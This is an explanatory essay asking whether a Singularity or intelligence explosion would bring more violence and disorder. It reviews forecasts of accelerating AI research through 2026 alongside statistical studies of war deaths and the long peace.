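# Would Faster Technology After a Singularity Bring More Harm and Disorder?

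## What is being claimed?

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human drives technology forward faster than people can follow. Most people who expect it hope for great benefits, including far longer lives and an end to most disease. Some of the same people fear that it would also bring more violence, more war and a collapse of social order, because it would speed up the development of weapons as well as cures. The question matters to transhumanists, who believe that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, because a Singularity would quickly supply the means. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism as both a movement to improve the human condition through technology and the study of that technology's promise and dangers.

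### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The core idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay by the statistician I. J. Good that later writers usually date to 1965. Good opened the essay by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society in ways nobody could imagine.

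The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this runaway the "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He noted that John von Neumann had used the same word in the 1950s to describe ever faster progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them, while humans can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised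 if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted a Singularity, by extrapolating the rate of technological progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that this rate rises because each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next and success attracts more resources. He estimated that the rate doubles about every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (Smooth doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000, which is the same order of magnitude.) His Singularity is the stretch where the curve becomes almost vertical. Growth rates stay finite throughout, and the change would be a break in history only from the perspective of people with unaided brains. He did not expect people's brains to remain unaided.

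These differences matter for any forecast of harm. In Vinge's Singularity, humans lose control. He thought extinction was possible and might not be the most frightening outcome, given how people treat animals. Kurzweil expected civilisation to remain human, with much cleverer members, and in such a world the familiar dangers of misuse and conflict would remain. Good did not commit to either outcome. People have since added to the confusion by using the term loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity but denied that there was any single tipping point.

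### Three explosions

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the supposed end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, since it may only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or stop after a few gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the difference precisely, using the level of technology $A$ and its proportional growth rate $g_A = \dot{A}/A$. If $g_A$ is constant, growth is only exponential. In an explosion, AI progress makes $g_A$ itself grow at a sustained proportional rate. A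 singularity in the mathematical sense is more extreme, since $A$ would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's curve is not a singularity in that sense, because its growth rate rises without ever becoming infinite.

A technology explosion is a large increase in the speed of invention across many fields, which could follow a singularity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of progress in less than a decade. To convey the scale, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten, which would put the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They expect the speed-up to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development and particle physics would still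 have to wait for slow or costly experiments.

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. A forum summary of the same argument, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, describes a loop in which better research yields better robots, which then build more robots. The three explosions need not all happen. Software could improve greatly while factories stay the same, in which case a design for a new pathogen would be a more immediate worry than an army of ten million drones.

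### What "more harm and disorder" could mean

The fear that a Singularity would make the world more violent contains at least three claims. The first is that more people would die when something goes wrong. The second is that things would go wrong more often. The third is that governments, laws and habits of cooperation would stop working.

Harm and disorder do not always occur together. The states that fought the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet most of them kept policing their streets and collecting taxes almost until the end. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with far less killing. A technology could also make wars rarer but more destructive, which is one common interpretation of the effect of nuclear weapons. Averages are of little help in such a case, particularly for the most extreme disasters. Bostrom separates hazards that humanity can endure, such as reactor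 meltdowns and volcanic eruptions, from existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because trial and error requires survivors who can learn from a disaster, people cannot rely on it to avoid extinction.

Total harm also differs from harm per person. If a technology explosion let the population grow tenfold while violent deaths doubled, the average person's risk of a violent death would fall to one fifth of what it was. Which figure matters more is a moral question that forecasting can't settle, but harm per person is the relevant figure for judging whether life would become more dangerous.

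A forecast of "more violence after the Singularity" may refer to the years of transition, when old institutions have to deal with new inventions, or to the settled period after them. The transition could be violent even if the settled period were the safest in history, or it could be calm and lead to a permanent tyranny. Evidence about one period is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Testing the claim requires comparing faster progress with slower progress, which reaches many of the same inventions later. Comparing a fast century with a world in which nobody invents anything more would show only that inventions carry dangers, which few people deny. Suppose, for illustration, that the next hundred years of technology carry a 10% chance of some great catastrophe, and that all of this technology arrives in ten years instead. If each invention carries its own fixed risk, the total stays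 at 10%, and the yearly risk is about ten times higher during those ten years. If the danger grows with the time that passes, as it does with missiles that someone might launch by mistake, the shorter period cuts the total to about 1%, provided that the danger ends when the period does. If people need time to learn how to live with each invention, the total rises above 10%. Most of the argument about acceleration is over which of these patterns the real dangers follow.

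MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to the last pattern. They observe that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. In their view, trouble comes from uneven speed, because fast technology with unchanged people resembles normal technology with people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress would be hard to handle and that preparation should start now, but it expressly stops short of concluding that rapid progress would be worse than the usual kind.

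### Can anyone say anything about it?

Bostrom's *FAQ* treats the claim that the Singularity will be abrupt as "logically distinct" from the claim that its results will be unpredictable, so the second claim needs its own argument. How fast a change happens doesn't determine whether its results can be foreseen. If the Singularity is by definition the point past which nothing can be foreseen, there is no basis for forecasting either an increase in violence or peace.

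Vinge's readers questioned him about this in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. In these posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated the Singularity as a claim about growth and tested it with an economist's usual measure, the growth of world product. He noted that growth sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers became enormously faster over the past century without raising growth much. Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans with goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and a developed science of minds, and groups of humans manage systems that no single member understands. He expected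 the future to be harder to foresee the further ahead one looks, as it always has been, but he did not expect a point beyond which nothing could be foreseen.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, made a more modest case for prediction. He argued that even insects anticipate people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. Even if humans were like ants beside a superhuman intelligence, they might still predict some things about it correctly.

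Vinge conceded more than his essay would suggest. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress and that it would bring advances "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he enjoyed speculating about what came next. Hanson replied, with some exasperation, that Vinge seemed to be saying that big changes will come when superhumans do.

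Hanson had the stronger argument, at least on the question of violence. A future that is only "less understandable" can still be forecast with wide margins of error, and if it were completely unpredictable, pessimists couldn't forecast it either. His case is strongest for the transition, when human governments, armies and firms still make many of the decisions. It is weaker for a later world, because economics and political science have most to offer where many parties compete for scarce things, and much less if a single superhuman agent has no rivals.

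In the same exchange, Finney gave an early account of how order might fail. He imagined new ideas leaving laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. He called this "social shear". Hanson replied that economies have always had more ideas than they could use, and that the rate at which people absorb change has long been the limit.

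### Four answers

One group of writers argues that faster technological progress would cause more harm. They expect new destructive technologies to reach more people and states before anyone has learned to control the earlier ones, a fear that the computer scientist Bill Joy made famous. Several conclude that humanity should practise relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology or the research that leads to it.

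Others think that defences improve as dangers grow. The science that makes a new disease possible also makes its vaccine possible, and a richer and cleverer society has more ways to protect itself. Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangerous machines were feasible but still opposed relinquishment.

A third camp holds that the outcome depends on the order in which technologies are invented and on the institutions in place when they arrive. Bostrom gives the example of self-replicating nanomachines, microscopic robots that copy themselves. A global defence against them looks possible in principle but may be harder to build than the machines, and the world would be exposed until it was ready. The natural policy is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first.

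Sceptics reply that the acceleration will not happen as described, because ideas get harder to find or because experiments and institutions limit how fast technology can advance. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided and that many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. If the sceptics are right, the question is the older one of how societies cope with ordinary technical change.

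Transhumanists fall into more than one of these camps. The *FAQ* says they differ widely on how probable Vinge's scenario is, although almost all who expect a Singularity expect it this century. People can also be enthusiastic about the technology and still think that developing it is dangerous. Bostrom wrote that it would be "unduly optimistic" to assume a less than 20% chance of an existential disaster before humanity has the opportunity to become posthuman, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He conceded that any such number has a large subjective element, and he gave no calculation. His estimate covers every cause he could think of, including engineered disease, hostile AI, nuclear war and dangers nobody has noticed yet, and he added that human choices could raise or lower it. Because the figure is for the whole period of development, someone could accept it and still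 want faster progress, on the ground that the risk of nuclear war mounts with every year of waiting.

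## Would technology really advance that fast?

The forecast of a century of invention in a decade rests on comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort worldwide grows less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, which multiply to give the 25-fold growth.

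While AI does only a small share of the world's research, growth in AI research effort barely affects the total. Once AI effort matches human effort, it soon makes up most of the total, which then grows much faster than its earlier 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about eighteen years, but their argument works with either figure.

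Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year. A rough check gives a similar figure of at least 500-fold. A research workforce growing at 4% a year becomes about 50 times larger over a century, and doing the same work ten times faster takes at least ten times as many people.

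They then ask how much AI effort might grow in the decade after it matches human effort. In their conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms and more chips still raise AI effort fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which their model converts into more than three hundred years of progress. In the aggressive case, AI effort grows 25-fold a year. Their forecast of a technology explosion therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, which they consider roughly as likely as not.

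Research requires experiments as well as thinking, and slow experiments could limit how fast technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that abundant thinking would allow much better experiments, that simulations could replace some of them, and that high returns would attract investment in equipment and robots. To allow for any remaining delays, they raise the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative case.

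Their other reply is that progress is an average across fields, so a century of progress in a decade could happen even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields moved fast enough. This makes the forecast much weaker than it first appears, because a world with a century of new mathematics and no new medicines would be very different from the one we would otherwise expect in 2125.

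The argument also depends on AI matching human researchers. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades and quite possible within one. Progress since then has been faster than the trend they cited, in which the length of task that leading models can complete doubled about every seven months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about three months since 2024 and say that, if the trend continued, models could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

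### The feedback loop and the parameter r

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, study the feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse could leave out, in which AI does all the research that goes into better AI software, and the better software makes this AI workforce larger or more capable. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. If models as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

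Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a balance between two forces. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality $A$ as

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds to the pace, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Under full automation they take $E$ to be proportional to $A$. The proportional growth rate of software is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and the result turns on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort. Roughly, each doubling of research input brings $r$ doublings of software quality.

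- If $r$ is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.
- If $r$ is exactly 1, the two forces cancel out and software keeps growing at a constant rate.
- If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, for as long as $r$ stays there.

Chan and colleagues use central estimates for three branches of AI research from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values of $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

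This result is fragile. Two of the three 90% intervals reach well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. An average $\lambda$ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the duplication that Chan and colleagues list as slowing progress. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and keeping the same $r$ lengthens the 17 months to only about two years. Lowering $r$ has a much larger effect. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $r$ at 1.1, the tenfold speed-up takes about five and a half years.

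Chan and colleagues suspect that one factor inflates the estimates. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. Other factors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

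### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions. The calculation already accounts for one of them, diminishing returns, through $r$, but it doesn't include the other three.

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas and data to train models. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Computing power is less of a constraint if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, as they sometimes do. Data are a constraint mainly where feedback is slow. An AI system can produce its own training data by checking proofs or timing programs, but it can't find out as quickly whether a treatment works in patients.

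Tasks that resist automation also limit the speed-up. If machines did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. For the speed-up to continue, the share left to people has to keep shrinking. In an economic model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, explosive growth is possible in principle if automation spreads fast enough, but there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

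The last friction is waiting, since training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord focuses on such delays and calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the "generation time". The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, which he shows matters a great deal. If each loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. Reaching infinite capability in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

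The calculation by Chan and colleagues shows why this is a practical concern. Each doubling takes so much less time than the last that an endless series of them would finish in about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that their equations fail at that limit, but the equations may fail earlier, since the ninth doubling would have to take only about two weeks. A fast pace remains possible, because one training run can deliver several doublings at once and developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. But the gains would compound less often than the equations assume.

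Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off as the technology approaches some limit. He thinks infinite growth is unlikely for anything resembling general intelligence. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up with no explosion would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

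### The sceptics

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. It argues that defenders of this claim assume the growth they need to prove. As Riley Harris explains in a summary of the paper, ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, took so much more labour and money between 1971 and 2014 that research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Progress in AI also needs many components to improve together, so one slow component can hold back the rest. Physical and financial limits also tighten as technology advances.

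Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows nearly as fast as hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

Thorstad finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he pointed to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that one such example shows the relation holding at one level of intelligence, while an explosion requires it to keep holding as intelligence increases. He also objects that Bostrom attributed decades of steady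 hardware improvement to roughly constant effort, when that effort had been rising steeply.

Much of this is right, and the demand for evidence is fair. But progress can accelerate despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity if the workforce grows fast enough. A commenter on Harris's summary made the same point about standard growth models, and Thorstad replied that he had never claimed diminishing returns were decisive, only that overcoming them requires a strong argument. Estimates of $r$ are a shaky attempt at such an argument. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess programs improve linearly in Elo, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. And MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case doesn't require enormously intelligent minds, only a great many competent ones.

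Critics of Kurzweil object to forecasting by extending curves. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, has long argued that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that believers in the Singularity mistake a few impressive trends for the progress of technology as a whole. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker adds that Moore's law is ending as transistors approach the size of atoms. These objections are strong against Kurzweil, whose forecast is an extrapolation, but weaker against a forecast that is based on a mechanism and allows for a limit, because an S-curve can still rise a very long way before it flattens.

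A more practical difficulty is slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish adoption by people and organisations from progress in AI methods and the development of useful products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories took about as long to reorganise around electric motors. So far, surveys of businesses support this forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. However, slow adoption by ordinary firms is weak evidence of slow adoption by AI companies, which build the tools and have the strongest reason to use them.

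AI researchers as a group have taken a middle position. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)* asked them how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was in the 41% to 60% range, much as it had been in 2016. Across this and related questions about what would follow human-level AI, the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

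### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI now does a large part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, and that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second figure. Neither figure measures how fast research advances. The work people delegate to AI may be the easier part, and AI can write code faster than anyone can test what it was written to do. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

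Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, defined by the same ratio as $r$. They set it at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much better algorithms raise a model's capability, which they put at about 6.5, measured on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The third is how much a more capable model adds to research. For the product to exceed 1, the third quantity must be greater than 1/6.5, so each extra point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by more than about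 15%.

The best available estimate of how much AI raises engineers' productivity is below the required 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

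The fourfold figure is very probably too high, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. The threshold is also uncertain. It drops from 15% to 11% if the return to research, $r$, is about 1.4, the average that Chan and colleagues use. At 1.9, the top of their central range, it drops to about 8%, and the fourfold figure would put Anthropic slightly over it. This comparison is rough because the two papers count research inputs differently, but it shows that Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion depends on a low $r$ as well as on weak gains from AI.

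An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 chose better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both results come from the companies and neither measures total progress, but both suggest a recent rise. Ord warns that a loop may strengthen or weaken over time, so no measurement over a short period can settle whether an explosion will follow.

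Evidence up to late 2026 supports a large and growing contribution from AI to AI research, but not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. It is less informative about technology in general. A century of progress in a decade remains a reasonable forecast for fields that depend mostly on thinking and computing, if AI comes to match human researchers there. For technology as a whole, including factories and medicine, it is still a conjecture.

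### What each view implies for harm

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have years to notice accidents, write rules and train staff before a new system is in general use. But slow adoption protects people only if dangerous uses spread slowly too. A criminal gang can start using a new model without the approval that a hospital needs from regulators and its own doctors.

If Ord's plain tenfold speed-up is closer to the truth, safety depends mainly on how much new technology arrives before anyone can respond, and little on whether growth could be infinite. He warns that faster research would bring larger jumps in ability from one model to the next, removing the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful models. It would also widen the lead of a company or country that was only a few months ahead.

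Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would appear first in work that a machine can check for itself. This could do more harm than everything speeding up together, because computers might quickly produce designs for dangerous things while the vaccines and equipment that protect people waited for trials and factories. The danger may be smaller in software, where repairing a flaw can be as fast as finding it, although organisations still have to install the repair.

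## Have wars grown worse as technology advanced?

Weapons have improved greatly over the past few centuries, so history offers a partial test of the fear that better technology brings more violence. The result depends heavily on whether one measures total war deaths or war deaths as a share of the population.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known optimistic case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that violence of nearly every kind has declined over thousands of years and that the present is probably the most peaceful time in human history. By his account, the rise of the first states, about five thousand years ago, cut the rate of violent death roughly fivefold by reducing raids and feuds. European homicide rates fell tenfold to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. After 1945 the great powers stopped fighting one another, a pattern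 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace". Civil wars, genocides and terrorist attacks declined after the Cold War ended.

Pinker attributes the decline in violence to states that claimed a monopoly on force, the growth of trade, greater respect for the interests of women, the spread of literacy, travel and mass media, and a growing habit of treating violence as a problem to solve. He doesn't think human nature changed. Trade and mass media depend on technology, so if he is right, the progress that improved weapons also weakened people's motives for using them. He adds that the decline has been uneven and may not continue.

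The fall in homicide is unlikely to be due to chance, because murders are numerous and mostly unconnected. Most of the dispute is about large wars, which are rare.

### Fat tails

A few enormous wars account for most war deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), illustrates it with height. If Americans' heights still averaged 1.7 metres but were distributed like the sizes of wars, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

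Clauset fits a power law to the sizes of wars, in which the probability of a war with $x$ battle deaths is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. He estimates $\alpha$ at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. The chance that such a war reaches at least $x$ deaths then falls in proportion to $x^{-0.53}$, so wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times rarer. Out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 would reach 100,000, nine would reach a million, and two or three would reach ten million and cause most of the deaths.

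The risk of a very large war can go unnoticed for a long time. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, note that two of the 362 wars in their data from 1816 to 1945, or about 0.6%, were at least as large as the First World War. If every new war had that chance of growing so large, there would still be a 30% chance that none of the next 200 wars would do so.

### Is the peace since 1945 a trend?

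Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected estimates for 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Extremely deadly wars were common enough that the average number of deaths looked infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they transformed the figures to allow for that ceiling, fitted the largest conflicts with statistical methods for rare extremes, and converted the result back. They estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths for conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with deaths scaled to the population of 2015. The recorded average is about 18 million, so the historical record probably understates the danger.

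They also found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts begin. Without the scaling, conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but the intervals varied widely, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of change.

Spagat and van Weezel raise two serious objections. Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers examine their data, so nobody can check the result. And a single test covering two thousand years can miss a recent change. For example, 500 flips of a fair coin followed by 65 flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads would probably look like flips of one fair coin. Cirillo and Taleb write that the data are neither for nor against a lasting change. Taleb makes a stronger claim in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, but their evidence supports only the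 more cautious statement.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the pattern of wars between states changed after the Second World War. He used the Correlates of War project's public records, which list 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Large wars, which he defined as the top quarter by size (26,625 or more battle deaths), began about every six years between 1823 and 1939 and about every thirteen years between 1940 and 2003.

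To see whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset kept the dates of the wars, gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole record, and repeated this many times. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the years after 1940. About 11% had a stretch as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939. Clauset estimates that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could distinguish it from good luck on statistical grounds alone. If the underlying pattern of wars has not changed, the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War within a century is about 43%.

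This doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data would fit equally well if wars with more than five million battle deaths had become extremely rare after 1945. Clauset accepts that a modest change may have happened. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

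The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also rejected the idea that war is dying out, in *Only the Dead* (2019). Using Correlates of War data on disputes and wars, he examined how often states use force against each other separately from how deadly their wars become. He found that states used force less often after the Cold War, but found no long decline before that and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow extremely deadly.

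Spagat and van Weezel reached a more hopeful conclusion by counting battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. They included civil wars, which gave them 574 wars from 1816 to 2007. They split this period in two and, for each size of war, found the share of earlier wars that were at least that large. They then calculated how likely the later record would be if that share had stayed the same. The evidence leaned towards a decline but was never statistically significant when they split the period at 1945, though it often was when they split it at 1950. They conclude that wars killing more than 40 people per 100,000, now equal to over three million battle deaths, have become less likely. For wars as large as the First World War, they think there is still too little data.

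Moving the date to 1950 puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the violent period. A researcher who chooses the date after seeing the data can make a decline look more certain than it is. Spagat and van Weezel cite two other teams that searched for a turning point without assuming a date. Both found substantial evidence for 1950, but the evidence for other dates, including 1912 and 1965, was as strong or stronger.

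Dividing by population matters even more than the date, because the decline largely disappears without it. Clauset objects that this division assumes doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. That is a good reason not to use the per-person figure to measure how warlike people are, but it still measures the danger to an average person. The two findings are compatible because world population grew about sixfold over the period Clauset studied, so if wars stayed the same size, each person's risk fell without people becoming more peaceful.

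### Larger populations

The size of societies may also explain part of the longer decline in violence that Pinker describes. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, compared small societies with states. Across 295 societies, the number of fighters grew roughly as population to the power 0.86, so a society ten times larger fields about seven times as many fighters, and a smaller share of its people fight. But deaths grew faster than the fighting force. In 430 conflicts, a force ten times larger had about fifteen times as many deaths, or about 50% more per fighter.

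For whole populations, Oka and colleagues used figures from the two world wars. A country with ten times the population lost about 6.6 times as many people, a third fewer per head. This evidence is weaker because the margin of error includes no fall at all in the share of people who die. Among states alone, the number of fighters also grows almost in proportion to population, so the falling share of fighters mostly reflects the difference between small societies and states.

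Oka and colleagues suggest that large societies send a smaller share of their people to fight because armies are costly to train, feed and house, not because their members are less violent. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt made a similar argument from data on chimpanzee communities, small human societies and the world wars. Pinker replied in Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* that life was still far more dangerous for an average person outside states. He is right if his figures for small societies hold, but forecasting also depends on why large societies send a smaller share to fight. If cost limits the size of armies, an industrial explosion could loosen that limit, because factories could supply armed drones without taking people away from other work.

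### The figures for 2025

Clauset's data stop in 2003 and Spagat and van Weezel's in 2007, and the world has since become more violent. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a leading source on organised violence, counted about 244,600 deaths from such violence in 2025, as reported in Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026). That was up from almost 160,000 in 2024, according to *Organized violence 1989–2024* by Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025). Only 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, and 2022 were deadlier than 2025 in a series that starts in 1989.

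The UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in its data on such conflicts, which start in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62% of all battle-related deaths. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed around 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary force took the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

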